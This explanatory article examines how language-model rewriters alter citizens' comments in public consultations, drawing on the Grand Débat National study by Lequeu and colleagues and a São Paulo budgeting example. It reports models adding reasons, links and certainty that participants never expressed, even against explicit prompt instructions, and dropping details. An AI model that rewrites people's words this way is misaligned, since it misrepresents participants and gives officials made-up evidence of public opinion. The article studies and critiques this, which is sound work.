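# How AI rewriting adds coherence, reasons and settled meanings to unclear public comments

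## What a rewriter can add to a comment

In a public consultation, a government or other body asks people for their views before it makes a decision. Much of the response is free text, such as form fields, letters and notes from hearings. The Grand Débat National, a nationwide consultation that France ran in 2019, gave researchers 355,000 answers to its open-ended questions. Few organisers have the staff to read that much text closely, so some have begun to use large language models for part of the reading.

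Some of these systems use a language model, here called a *rewriter*, to restate each comment more clearly before they sort or summarise the comments. The people whose comments it restates are called *participants*. The rewriter's instructions are to make each comment clearer without adding content. This is fairly easy with a tidy paragraph but much harder with *non-fluent input*, meaning text or speech that is broken, very short, ungrammatical or hard to follow, whatever the cause. A clear sentence needs a subject, a claim and usually a link to the next sentence, and a non-fluent comment may not contain them.

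### From comment to result

In a consultation of this kind, organisers collect comments, rewrite them, group similar ones, summarise the groups and, openly or not, give some comments more influence than others.

In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) built the early part of such a pipeline for the Grand Débat. They took the answers to a closing question, which asked whether citizens had anything to add on a theme such as taxation or the ecological transition, and kept the roughly 240,000 that were 30 to 600 characters long. One model splits each answer into single-topic units. Another labels the parts of each unit as statements, proposed solutions or premises, and rewrites the unit so that it makes sense alone. The rewriter has to restore any context lost in the split, such as what "it" referred to, and remove marks of personal style so that all the units read alike.

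Software groups texts by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then putting similar lists together. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public-comment analysis, did this with short "main argument" labels written by four language models and a human annotator. It merged labels with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 or more (1 would mean that two embeddings point in the same direction), so "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" counted as one concept. The software compares the labels, not the comments, so if a model misread a comment, the error stays in the label until someone checks the original.

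*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports early trials of Anthropic's model Claude for the summarising step. Polis is a platform on which participants post short statements and vote on one another's. *Weighting* is any step that gives some comments more influence on the result than others. Polis does this openly, with an algorithm that decides which statements voters are likely to see. Weighting can also happen without anyone choosing it. A summary has room for only a few points, and the points it leaves out can't influence people who read only the summary.

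Organisers can analyse public comments without rewriting them, so those who rewrite do so by choice and for a reason. In *Traceable by Design*, for example, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) processed 4,322 submissions to a European Commission call for evidence and tied all 15,368 of their model's topic annotations to verbatim quotations from the submissions.

### Why organisers rewrite

Lequeu and colleagues tidy comments into single-topic units early, partly because a single contribution to the Grand Débat might mix facts, complaints, proposals and demands on several policies, so it doesn't fit well into any one group. Their other reason is democratic: these units are simple enough for small models that a public body can run on its own machines, and for older clustering methods that an outsider can inspect, so the body doesn't have to give the raw text to a large proprietary model and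 trust the output.

Another argument for rewriting is fairness. People of higher socioeconomic status tend to write more clearly, so Lequeu and colleagues want a uniform style that helps the later steps treat all citizens alike. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) goes further, arguing that leaving a comment exactly as written is not neutral, because institutions have their own ways of writing and officials may disregard people who have not mastered them. Developers typically train summarising models on news articles and government reports, so these models are also more likely to misread or overlook an informal comment from a marginalised resident. A rewriter could turn that resident's story into a structured argument of the kind that officials and models handle better.

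Older forms of participation are hardly fairer. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers and non-native speakers. Officials also rewrite comments. Sousa, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities*, describe how São Paulo's staff turn residents' demands into standard budget language each September, so that "build daycare center" becomes "expansion of daycare network". A resident who wanted a building on a particular corner might not recognise the second phrase. If someone is going to rephrase the demand anyway, helping residents as they write looks like a gain.

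The argument for rewriting is that human and machine readers favour fluent text, and fluency tracks education and class, so raw comments give educated participants an advantage that rewriting removes. This is a serious argument, and anyone who objects to rewriting should answer it. But its evidence is weaker than its reasoning, because Sharoff offers the overlooked informal comment as a plausible scenario and does not measure it. Rewriting also removes the disadvantage only if the official still receives the participant's own view. In 2023, Small and colleagues considered letting a model advise Polis users on their wording. They worried that it could distort people's meaning and erase vernacular speech, and thought the safest help might be to suggest splitting a compound comment in two.

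### Five kinds of change

An invented comment to a city transport consultation reads, "No buses after eigth. My mother work nights. Maybe a van? Like with the clinic thing." A rewriter might return, "Evening bus services should be extended because my mother works nights. Better transport would help local people stay in employment. The city should provide a van."

Correcting "eigth" and "work" is harmless because a reader would still have the same questions about the comment. The other edits settle things that the participant left open.

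The word "because" is *added coherence*, a link between points that the participant left unconnected. The mother's shifts may be the reason for wanting later buses, or they may explain why her child is filling in the form. The inserted word is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* lists several uses of "because" apart from introducing a reason for a claim, including explaining something and marking an order in time.

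The sentence about employment is a *supplied reason*, a justification that the author did not give. It sounds sensible and may well persuade a transport committee, but nothing in the comment supports it.

"No buses after eight" can also be read in two ways. A stranded passenger could write it as a complaint, and a resident on the route who wants quiet evenings could write it as a demand. The rewriter chose the complaint, and the line about night work makes that reading more likely. But this is still *resolved ambiguity*, because the rewrite presents one reading as the meaning where the original allowed several. Someone who sees only the rewritten version can't tell that the original was ambiguous.

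Then there is *raised certainty*. "Maybe a van?" was a tentative idea, and it has become something the city should do.

The last change is an omission. The model lacked the context to identify "the clinic thing", so it left the phrase out. A council officer might have understood it at once, if the clinic ran a shuttle last winter. This is probably the easiest of the five changes to miss, because the comment reads more smoothly without the phrase.

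An addition belongs on this list only if it appears nowhere in the contribution. If the participant had named the bus route two sentences earlier, a rewriter that put the number back would be restoring the participant's own words. Lequeu and colleagues call an addition *over-analysis* when the model adds analysis or a conclusion that the original lacked. In 100 rewrites that their annotators had needed to correct, over-analysis made up 72% of the errors.

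### Unstated premises

A defender of the rewriter could reasonably reply that the participant surely meant that the buses should run later because of the mother's job. People often leave out obvious steps, and a competent listener fills them in.

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an *enthymeme*. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer", which needs the unstated premise that George is not very strong. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) sets the idea out formally. Let P be the set of stated premises and c the conclusion. To reconstruct the argument is to find a set Δ of unstated elements such that

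P ∪ Δ ⊢ c,

where ⊢ means that c follows by classical logic. The researchers treat that condition as a mechanical check for completeness and nothing more. What may go into Δ has to come from somewhere else, in their case from a catalogue of recognised patterns of argument.

They need the catalogue because logic alone rules out almost no candidate premises. The philosopher Trudy Govier explains in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that one can always complete an argument by adding "if P, then c", or any of the indefinitely many statements that entail it. In the bus comment, Δ could be "my mother has no car", "night workers are a special case", or "a city owes transport to everyone who works". Each would complete the argument with a little more added, but they reflect quite different politics. The last would also be the easiest for an opponent to refute. Govier worries about sweeping premises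 for the same reason, since a critic who reads one into an argument may attribute to its author a claim that is easier to attack than anything the author wrote.

On Govier's account, people are committed to whatever their beliefs entail, but not to every claim that would entail their beliefs. Someone who thinks that all the city's buses stop running too early is committed to thinking so of the number 14, but someone who thinks so of the number 14 is not committed to any view about all the buses. A rewriter can therefore add an unstated conclusion fairly safely when the stated words entail it. Adding an unstated premise is riskier because the rewriter has to infer what might have supported a claim, and the author may never have believed it.

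People often disagree about which unstated premises connect one claim to another. In *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) asked annotators to write the premises that would connect pairs of claims from online debates. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) reports that, over 125 pairs, the answers varied substantially in wording and in the average number of premises. The annotators had no further instructions, which explains some of the variation, but a rewriter usually has no better guidance about what a commenter took for granted.

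It can be hard to tell whether a sentence gives a reason. The political scientists who annotated the Grand Débat agreed well on which passages were proposals, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.80, but the score was only 0.61 for premises and 0.52 for plain statements. When Lequeu and colleagues merged those two categories, agreement rose to 0.78, so much of the disagreement was about whether a citizen was justifying a proposal or just remarking on something. A rewriter that inserts "because" treats the sentence as a justification.

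Readers who must choose among several possible premises usually rely on the *principle of charity*. *Arguments IV*, a textbook chapter, teaches students to assume that the other person is rational and reasonable, and to fill gaps in a way that makes the argument strongest. It adds that doing so is "always somewhat speculative". In *Charity for moral reasons?*, Stevens (2021) distinguishes a strong principle, which the literature attributes to Michael Scriven, from Govier's more cautious "moderate charity". Govier considers a premise's plausibility along with what the arguer said and probably believed. She warns that a clear and cogent reconstruction can still misrepresent the original.

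How charitably to read a comment depends on the reader's purpose. *A New Approach to Charity*, a later chapter by Govier, records Jonathan Adler's view that charity serves knowledge, because a reader who wants to find out whether a conclusion is true can test it best with the best version of the argument. This approach suits an official who is looking for workable ideas about buses, since it hardly matters who supplied the reasons. It does not work for an official who has to report what residents think, because a premise added out of charity would be made-up evidence of their views. Officials tend to use the same consultation responses for both purposes, and a rewriter that helps with the first can spoil the responses for the second.

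### A dark street in São Paulo

*Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (Sousa, Machado and Vaz, 2025) gives an example that combines most of these changes. It discusses participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on items of public spending, and in particular Participe+, São Paulo's online platform for it. Many residents submit a single line, and there are too few facilitators to help them all. The paper suggests that a model could help instead.

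In one hypothetical example, a citizen writes, "The street in front of school is dark and dangerous." The model turns this into a proposal to "install additional lighting on 5th Avenue near Lincoln School" for the safety of students and pedestrians. It can then suggest adding four new street lamps and painted sidewalks, modeled on recent improvements in District 3.

| Detail | Where it came from |
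|---|---|
| A street in front of a school | Citizen |
| The street is dark | Citizen |
| The street is dangerous | Citizen |
| The names 5th Avenue and Lincoln School | Model, in the rewrite |
| More lighting as the remedy | Model, in the rewrite |
| Students and pedestrians as the people to protect | Model, in the rewrite |
| Four new lamps | Model, as a suggestion |
| Painted sidewalks | Model, as a suggestion |
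| The precedent in District 3 | Model, as a suggestion |

The street name is the most obvious addition but perhaps the least worrying. A platform could get it by asking for a location on a map, and a resident would notice a wrong one. The added request for lighting matters more. The citizen's phrase "dark and dangerous" makes two complaints, and the rewrite treats the first as the cause of the second. If the danger is speeding cars, the citizen may want a speed bump or a crossing guard. If it is robbery, the answer could be a patrol or more lamps. Govier considers it safe to add a conclusion that the stated words entail, but no particular remedy follows from this sentence. The word "additional" also implies that the street already has some lighting, when the citizen might have been reporting a broken lamp.

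Sousa and colleagues present this as a benefit. They argue that better grammar and more specific detail make a proposal easier to act on and easier for officials and other residents to evaluate, and they expect people with limited literacy or confidence to gain the most. The exchange is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often a real system would invent a street. The imagined tool is also a drafting assistant, so it may make suggestions that a rewriter in the strict sense may not.

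In the paper's longer scenario, a resident called Ana asks for a "computer lab for kids" and answers the model's questions about the problem, the place and the equipment. The model's draft includes a cost of $15,000 and more than 200 beneficiaries, neither of which Ana mentioned. The authors maintain that Ana remains the author, which has some merit because she sees the draft before it is submitted and can remove the figures. The citizens who wrote to the Grand Débat in 2019 could not correct their drafts this way, because the models rewrote their comments years later.

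## French citizens' comments rewritten for the Grand Débat National

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Grand Débat on 15 January 2019, after two months of protest by the Yellow Vests, a movement that began over a tax rise. According to a research note from Democracy International, the debate's immediate aim was to channel political emotion into discussion, and Macron hoped to turn anger into solutions. In a study released in January 2026 and published that July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Lequeu and colleagues had language models rewrite a sample of citizens' answers and paid political science students to check each rewrite against the original. The study is the most direct evidence available on what AI rewriting adds to real consultation comments.

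### Splitting, labelling and rewriting

Lequeu and colleagues call their three-step procedure *corpus clarification*. A short comment from their materials illustrates the steps: "Inequalities are too great; aid must be increased. The same goes for tax audits."

The procedure first splits the contribution into *argumentative units*, each on a single topic. This contribution has two, one about aid and one about tax audits. A unit can join passages that are separated in the original, and some of the text may not belong to any unit.

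The next step is to label the passages inside each unit. A *solution* proposes an action, such as increasing aid. A *statement* expresses a feeling or an observation, and a *premise* justifies or illustrates something else in the unit. "Inequalities are too great" could be a statement, if the citizen is only saying what is wrong with the country, or a premise, if it is the reason for more aid.

Finally, a model rewrites each unit so that it makes sense alone. "The same goes for tax audits" is unclear without the previous sentence, so the model has to take the missing demand from there and might write "Tax control must be strengthened." This restores what the citizen meant, since they did ask for an increase.

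The rewriter also gives every unit the same style. Lequeu and colleagues argue that this is fairer, citing research that links clear writing to socioeconomic status. In that research, *Comparison of Writing Skills of Students of Different Socioeconomic Status* (Dölek and Hamzadayı, 2018) compared texts by 120 eighth-graders in the Turkish province of Gaziantep. Pupils at the better-off schools scored higher on all sixteen measures, though a study of Turkish schoolchildren is weak evidence about French adults. On a scale that ran to 5, the gap was 0.58 points both for following the rules of writing and for backing up main ideas with supporting ones. A rewriter can correct a poorer pupil's grammar without changing the content, but it can only add supporting ideas by inventing them.

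Five native French speakers, all graduate students in political science, were paid €25 an hour to annotate 1,231 contributions, containing 2,285 units, for the Grand Débat study. Two people annotated some contributions so that the researchers could measure agreement. An annotator first marked and labelled the units by hand. The software then sent each unit for rewriting to a model chosen at random from four: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The annotator then had to change anything in the rewrite that kept it from perfectly representing the citizen's idea.

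For most of the project, annotators who disliked a rewrite could ask for another. This improved the dataset, but annotators discarded the models' worst rewrites without correcting them, which left no corrections to study. So for the last quarter of the contributions, Lequeu and colleagues required annotators to keep the first rewrite and edit it where necessary.

### The instructions to the models

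A model might invent reasons because its prompt told it to, so the prompt's wording matters. Lequeu and colleagues let the models consult the whole contribution for context but told them not to include information absent from the labelled passages. They also allowed the models to reuse arguments that were already clear and well written.

Another part of the prompt works against that ban. It calls for "the clear and self-sufficient argument" underlying the passages, in one sentence, with priority to the solution. Many comments have no underlying argument. A citizen who writes only that owners of cars with large engines should pay more tax, for example, has given no reason for it. A model that must return an argument can comply by supplying a plausible reason.

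The models also received the annotator's labels. If the annotator had marked a passage as a premise, the model could reasonably put "because" in front of it. But annotators often disagreed about that label. One citizen asked for fewer changes of speed limit and added, "Over 3 km near my house: 70-90-70-90-80-70-50". The list may be evidence for the request or just a complaint about the road, and annotators labelled it differently. Some of the added coherence in the rewrites may therefore have come from the annotator's interpretation.

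Lequeu and colleagues did not explore other prompts extensively, and they say that doing so might improve the results. The models added information even though the prompt explicitly banned it. It is not known how much they would have added if asked only to correct the language.

### What the annotators corrected

In this last phase, annotators corrected 26.7% of the rewrites. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 of these corrected rewrites, 25 from each model, and sorted the errors into four kinds.

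Over-analysis was by far the most common error. In one example, a citizen wanted cuts to the operating costs, benefits and number of elected officials. The model wrote that such cuts "would lead to significant savings in public spending." The annotator deleted the claim about savings and restored the plain demand.

This addition turns a demand into a prediction about the budget, which a finance ministry could refute by showing that the savings would be small. The citizen may not have cared about savings, since someone who resents politicians' privileges would want them cut even if that saved nothing.

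*Miscomprehension* covers rewrites that got the opinion wrong or left out something important. One model kept a proposal for an open-source browser, search engine and email service but dropped the citizen's plan to enlist all of Europe's universities. *Over-specificity* means including something the citizen wrote but the annotator left out of the unit, such as a jibe about protesters in a comment on respecting referendums. *Misformulation* means wording the right content awkwardly, often with a phrase introducing the argument.

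| Model | Rewrites corrected | Over-analysis | Miscomprehension | Over-specificity | Misformulation | Over-analysis as a share of all rewrites (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 76% | 8% | 4% | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 27.8% | 72% | 16% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 29.9% | 80% | 0% | 4% | 16% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 29.7% | 60% | 24% | 0% | 16% | 18% |
| All four | 26.7% | 72% | 12% | 3% | 13% | 19% |

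The 72% is a share of the errors in corrected rewrites, not of all rewrites. Annotators corrected 26.7% of the rewrites, so roughly 0.267 × 0.72 ≈ 0.19 of all rewrites, or about one in five, contained additions. This assumes that the 100 were typical of the corrected rewrites and that the uncorrected ones contained no additions.

GPT-4.1's rewrites needed the fewest corrections. However, each model's error share is based on only 25 rewrites, so chance could easily explain why the larger Llama made errors in 20 (80%) and the smaller one in 15 (60%). All four models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may add less to the comments.

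The assumption about untouched rewrites probably overstates how well the models did. Annotators saw the model's version before writing any of their own, and a reason that sounds right is easy to accept. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which people who saw a model's suggested labels moved strongly towards them and felt more confident, though they worked no faster. The effect may have been weaker in the French study, because its annotators were checking a text against its source rather than choosing labels in a subjective task, and they had read and labelled each comment before the rewrite appeared. Still, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, hid the model's answer until annotators had made their own first judgement, because of the risk that they would follow the model.

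The same problem inflates one measure of quality. Lequeu and colleagues scored each accepted draft by its similarity to the text that the annotator finally approved, using ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. After adjustment for rejected drafts, all four models averaged an estimated 0.90 or more, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.94. But the approved text was either the draft itself or an edited copy of it. On a later test, which used a different prompt and approved texts that had mostly begun as other models' drafts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.45. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports a similar effect, with F1 scores rising by as much as 0.56 on some labels when models were graded against labels that they had influenced.

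### Short comments grow and long ones shrink

Lequeu and colleagues also compared average lengths, in characters.

| Units | Citizen's text | Model's rewrite | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator corrected the rewrite | 143 | 178 | 120 |
| Annotator left the rewrite alone | 203 | 178 | 178 |

The rewrites averaged 178 characters in both groups, although the originals averaged 143 for the corrected units and 203 for the others. Average length therefore rose by about 24% in the first group and fell by about 12% in the second. A rewriter that only tidied the language should return longer text for longer comments. The averages fit better with one that pads short comments and trims long ones to produce a sentence of roughly standard length. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have helped to set that length.

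In one rewritten comment, most of the padding is a reason the citizen didn't give. The citizen wrote "Taxer les propriétaires des grosses cylindrées", a call to tax the owners of vehicles with large engines. The model lengthened this from 47 characters, including the full stop, to 110. Eight of the 63 added characters are "Il faut" (roughly "we must") and its spaces, which make the fragment a full sentence. The other 55 add the reason, that the tax would encourage people to choose less polluting vehicles.

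The averages could have other explanations. Annotators decided which group each rewrite fell into, and an added clause is easier to spot when the original has only a few words. Longer comments may have gained reasons that nobody noticed while losing more text elsewhere. Some of the growth in short comments will also have been legitimate, because replacing "the same" with what it refers to adds words. An average of 178 could also include many short comments that barely grew. Settling this would require plotting each comment's length before and after rewriting.

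When annotators corrected a rewrite, they cut it by 58 characters on average, which left it 23 characters shorter than the citizen's own text. They removed more length than the models had added, so some of the citizens' words must have been lost too, dropped by either the model or the annotator.

A different count gives firmer evidence of padding. In 331 of 828 corrected rewrites (40%), the annotator only deleted words from the model's version, ignoring changes to punctuation. Some of those deletions were probably introductory phrases, but the 40% also leaves out cases like the one about public spending, where the annotator removed the mention of savings and then had to repair the sentence.

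Heavy rewriting did not reliably indicate a faulty rewrite. Lequeu and colleagues counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each citizen's text into the model's. The average was 128 in the units that annotators corrected and 145 in those they left alone. The models reworded comments even when nothing needed fixing, as they also do with learners' English. An organiser who sent only the most heavily altered rewrites for human review would miss many invented reasons. Dividing the count by the length of the original works better, giving about 0.90 changes per character for the corrected units and 0.71 for the rest.

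### Training a smaller model on the corrections

If annotators keep deleting the same kind of addition, a model can learn from the deletions. Lequeu and colleagues *fine-tuned* several small open models, meaning they trained them further on pairs of units and approved rewrites. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The best rewriter was Google's Gemma-2-9b, which has nine billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor.

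The researchers read 100 of its rewrites and found over-analysis in two. They compare this with 19% for GPT-4.1. That figure matches the estimate for all four models together, while GPT-4.1 alone comes to about 15%, but the fall is large with either number. They also give examples from the test set, translated here into English.

| Citizen's comment | What the first model added | What the fine-tuned model wrote |
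|---|---|---|
| Tax owners of large-engine vehicles | The aim of encouraging less polluting vehicles | The comment, unchanged |
| Government subsidies to sterilise stray cats | The aim of protecting animals better | A full sentence asking for the subsidies |
| Collection centres for clothing, childcare items and toys for sick or foster children, with the same for animals and recycling | A claim that the centres would give targeted help "in addition to traditional taxation" | A call for the centres, without the list of items |

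The stray cats example shows how easily a reason supplied by the model can be wrong. A person might want the cats sterilised out of kindness, or because they fight under the bedroom window every night. The reference to taxation in the last example probably came from the prompt, which included the theme of the questionnaire. The citizen's comment did not mention taxes, but the model worked the theme into the argument.

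The fine-tuned model handled all three reasons well but left out the clothing, childcare items and toys. The researchers found miscomprehension in 12 of the 100 rewrites, mostly from this kind of over-simplifying. For the original four models, the rate was about 3% of all rewrites (0.267 × 0.12). The two rates are not strictly comparable, because annotators flagged the earlier errors while editing, whereas the researchers searched specifically for the later ones. Even so, training on corrections that were mostly deletions may have taught the model to leave things out.

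Lequeu and colleagues consider omissions less serious for democratic purposes than over-analysis, because an omission adds nothing that the citizen did not express. They are right that omissions don't create false evidence of what people think, but omissions can remove the part of an idea that someone could act on, as when a resident's suggestion of a toy collection for foster children is recorded only as "collection centers".

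The researchers also used another model, GPT-4.1-nano, to compare 348 pairs of rewrites. It chose the fine-tuned model's version in 231 cases (66%) and the original draft in 91 (26%), with 26 ties. The instructions to GPT-4.1-nano warned against added justifications. In the example they gave, a citizen demanded, in capitals, a cut in the president's salary, and the worse of two rewrites added that the cut would "limit public spending". Given those instructions, the results are some evidence that the fine-tuned model supplies fewer reasons.

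The judge's assessment is poor evidence about added coherence. A second example in its instructions uses the comment about inequality, aid and tax audits, and the better rewrite says that tax control must be strengthened "because inequality is too high." The researchers treat this reason as restored context. But the citizen's phrase "the same goes for tax audits" might carry over both the demand and its reason, or only the demand. A citizen might want more audits because cheating is wrong. A judge given this example is unlikely to object when a rewriter joins two of a citizen's points with a "because" of its own.

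The comparison also mixes two changes, the fine-tuning and a new prompt. The original drafts came from the prompt that included an instruction to find an underlying argument. For the fine-tuned model, Lequeu and colleagues wrote a plainer prompt, with instructions to correct errors, add any context the reader would need, and copy out a segment that was already clear. The new wording may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. GPT-4.1 received the new wording too, along with a worked example, and its rewrites still matched the approved ones less closely than the fine-tuned model's did (a ROUGE-L score of 0.45 against 0.60).

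Oddly, the judge also preferred the fine-tuned model's versions to the human annotators', by 194 to 111 with 43 draws. Lequeu and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because most of the annotators' versions were edited model drafts that kept some of the models' rephrasing, while the fine-tuned model stayed closer to the citizen's words. That would fit the research on anchoring.

### Tidier clusters

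Organisers rewrite comments partly to group them, so Lequeu and colleagues tested whether rewriting improved the groups. They turned the texts into embeddings, compressed these into fewer dimensions, and used an algorithm that finds dense regions and treats each as a cluster. To measure the result they used the silhouette score. For each text, let *a* be its average distance from the other texts in its cluster and *b* its average distance from the texts in the nearest other cluster. Then

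s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the text is close to its own cluster and far from the others. Clustering the rewrites instead of the original units raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.59. The Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between them, improved only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46 (lower is better).

GPT-4.1-nano then judged the coherence of pairs of texts from the same cluster, with 100 comparisons for each of the consultation's four themes. It rated pairs of units more coherent than pairs of whole contributions 84% of the time, and pairs of rewrites more coherent than pairs of units 91% of the time.

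The 91% result could reflect only a preference for good grammar, so Lequeu and colleagues added a control in which both pairs were units in the citizens' own words. One pair came from a cluster that the software had built from the original units, and the other from a cluster built from the rewrites. The judge chose the pair from the rewrite-based cluster 90% of the time. The judge did not see the rewrites, so their polish could not have affected the choice. This is good evidence that the software sorted comments by subject more accurately after rewriting.

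The judge's instructions define a better group as one that is more specific and in which every text treats the same subject in the same way. They do not include checking whether the people in a group meant the same thing, so the judge's assessments do not show whether the clusters were also more faithful.

Suppose one citizen writes "Tax big engines" and another writes "Big cars should pay, they block my street." If a rewriter adds the aim of cutting pollution to both comments, their embeddings move closer together and the software may put them in one cluster. The silhouette score goes up. In the control test, the judge would see two demands to charge the owners of big cars and would probably call them consistent. Neither test would show that the citizens never mentioned pollution. A rewriter that replaced every comment about cars with the same sentence would get the best possible silhouette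 score, because every distance within the cluster would be zero, so *a* = 0 and *s* = *b*/*b* = 1.

Invented reasons probably explain little of the gain that Lequeu and colleagues measured. If the rewrites they clustered had about as few errors as the fine-tuned model's, only about two in 100 contained over-analysis. Corrected spelling, restored context and shared phrasing are likelier causes, and they help software recognise a common topic. Omissions are harder to rule out, because comments look more alike without the details that set them apart.

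Researchers could test faithfulness directly by showing readers two original contributions from the same cluster and asking whether the two citizens want the same thing for the same reason. This test matters most when an official will read only a summary of the cluster.

### The full corpus

Lequeu and colleagues then automatically processed 239,798 contributions into 300,748 units, and Democratic Commons, the project behind the research, has put the dataset online. Annotators did not check these rewrites. If over-analysis affects 2% of them, about 6,000 contain something that the citizen never expressed. At the earlier rate of 19%, the number would have been about 57,000. The 2% estimate rests on two errors in a sample of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, or about 21,000 units. If 12% of the rewrites get an opinion wrong or leave out something important, about 36,000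 are affected.

These projections may be too low because the sample was not typical of the corpus. The researchers chose comments for the hand-annotated set evenly across the range of lengths, and those comments averaged 1.9 units each, compared with 1.3 in the full corpus. The software may have split comments less finely than the annotators did, but a more likely explanation is that the full corpus has a larger share of short comments. Premises are also less common in the full corpus, at 12.4% of labelled passages compared with 20.9% in the hand-annotated set. The original four models tended to pad short comments that gave no reason, and the fine-tuned model will have processed many of these.

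It is hard to find out whose comments changed most. The *Grand Debat API*, datamaestro-text's guide to the raw data, lists the type of author and a postcode for each record, but no field for education or first language. A researcher could use postcodes as a rough guide to income and compare the rewrites from richer and poorer areas. Until someone does, the claim that a uniform style treats citizens alike remains untested.

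Lequeu and colleagues are open about another cost. They warn that standardising comments can discard sentiment, nuance and the contributor's own voice, and they think that a good analysis should not completely forget the original form. Their figures for *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, suggest how much of that voice goes. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

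exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token after seeing the ones before it. Measured with a small Llama model, the citizens' units scored 10.0, the models' rewrites 4.6 and the annotators' corrected versions 5.9. Two of the three other models that the researchers used for scoring gave a similar pattern. Fixing spelling will account for part of the drop. But the human corrections recovered only about a quarter of it, so most of the models' way of writing stayed in the text after the annotators had finished.

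The citizen who demanded in capitals that the president's pay be cut first complained about people who are out of touch with reality. The rewrite that the judge's instructions treat as correct keeps the demand that the salary "must be lowered" but omits the complaint. An official who wanted to know how angry people were in 2019 would need a link from each rewrite to the original comment, much as Bertaglia and colleagues link every item they extract to a verbatim quotation.

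## Ambiguous sentences and silent pauses

Some comments don't contain enough information to fix what their authors meant, but a rewriter still has to write something. Bayes' rule describes how a careful reader would choose among the possible meanings. If *m* is a meaning and *t* is the text, then

P(m | t) ∝ P(t | m) × P(m).

P(m) is the *prior*, the probability, before reading the comment, that a person meant *m*. P(t | m) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone who meant *m* would write the text *t*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader multiplies the two numbers for each meaning and scales the results to add up to 1. If the text is about equally likely under every meaning, the likelihoods nearly cancel out and the result is close to the prior.

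### "No more house for student"

Suppose a town asks residents about student housing, and one writes, "No more house for student." The writer could be a neighbour who is tired of noisy rentals and opposes new student housing, or a student who has searched for a month and found no rooms left.

Assume that 70% of the people who comment on the subject oppose student housing and 30% complain of a shortage. Assume also that the likelihood of this wording is 0.5 for an opponent and 0.4 for someone complaining of a shortage. (Real likelihoods for an exact sentence would be tiny, but only their ratio matters.)

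| Meaning | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability given the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes student housing | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.745 |
| Complains of a shortage | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.255 |

The comment has moved the probability of opposition only from 0.70 to 0.745. Nearly all of the reader's confidence comes from the prior.

Suppose that 100 people send in this sentence, of whom about 75 oppose student housing and about 25 want more of it. A rewriter that always writes the likelier meaning turns all 100 comments into objections. Each rewrite looks defensible when checked alone, but together they overstate the opposition by about 25 people. With these likelihoods, the rewriter chooses this meaning whenever the prior for opposition is above 4/9, so the town would seem unanimous whether 45% or 95% of its commenters were opposed.

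A rewriter could instead guess at random, choosing opposition 74.5% of the time. That would get the totals about right, but it would match the author's meaning in only about 62 comments out of 100 (0.745² + 0.255² ≈ 0.62), compared with about 75 if it always guessed opposition. Developers who score rewrites one at a time will therefore prefer always guessing opposition, which turns every minority comment into an objection.

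The rewriter is less likely to misread a clearer writer. Suppose another student writes, "Students can't find anywhere to live," and that this sentence has a likelihood of 0.4 if the writer is complaining of a shortage and 0.01 if the writer opposes student housing. Multiplying by the priors of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.12 and 0.007, so the probability of a shortage complaint is about 0.945, even though the prior favours opposition. Both students have the same complaint, but the rewriter records the clearer student correctly and the other as an opponent. A neighbour who opposes the housing and writes as badly as the first student is still recorded correctly, because the rewriter guesses opposition.

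The prior may also be wrong for these commenters. A language model gets its expectations mostly from its training text and has no survey of the town. If most people who write to this consultation in broken English are overseas students, the right prior for them might be 0.6 for a shortage, and the shortage reading would then be more likely, with a probability of about 0.55.

Models can add reasons in the same way. If a comment demands a tax on large engines without saying why, the motive could about equally well be worry over pollution or resentment of the rich. A model that has to give a reason will tend to give the more common one. This may explain much of the over-analysis in the Grand Débat rewrites.

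Language models are not programmed with Bayes' rule, and their guesses may depart from it. The rule also does not require discarding the less likely meaning. A Bayesian reader of the housing comment would still assign a 25% probability to the writer wanting more housing. That possibility is lost only when the rewriter has to produce one clear sentence.

### How well models notice ambiguity

A rewriter could avoid the mistake by recognising when a comment has two readings and leaving it unchanged. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an early test of whether models can recognise ambiguity. It has 1,645 pairs of English sentences, about 35% of them ambiguous. Linguistics students judged whether one sentence in each pair supported, contradicted or left open the other, and wrote out a separate version for each reading. For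 example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can report an accident or express a worry.

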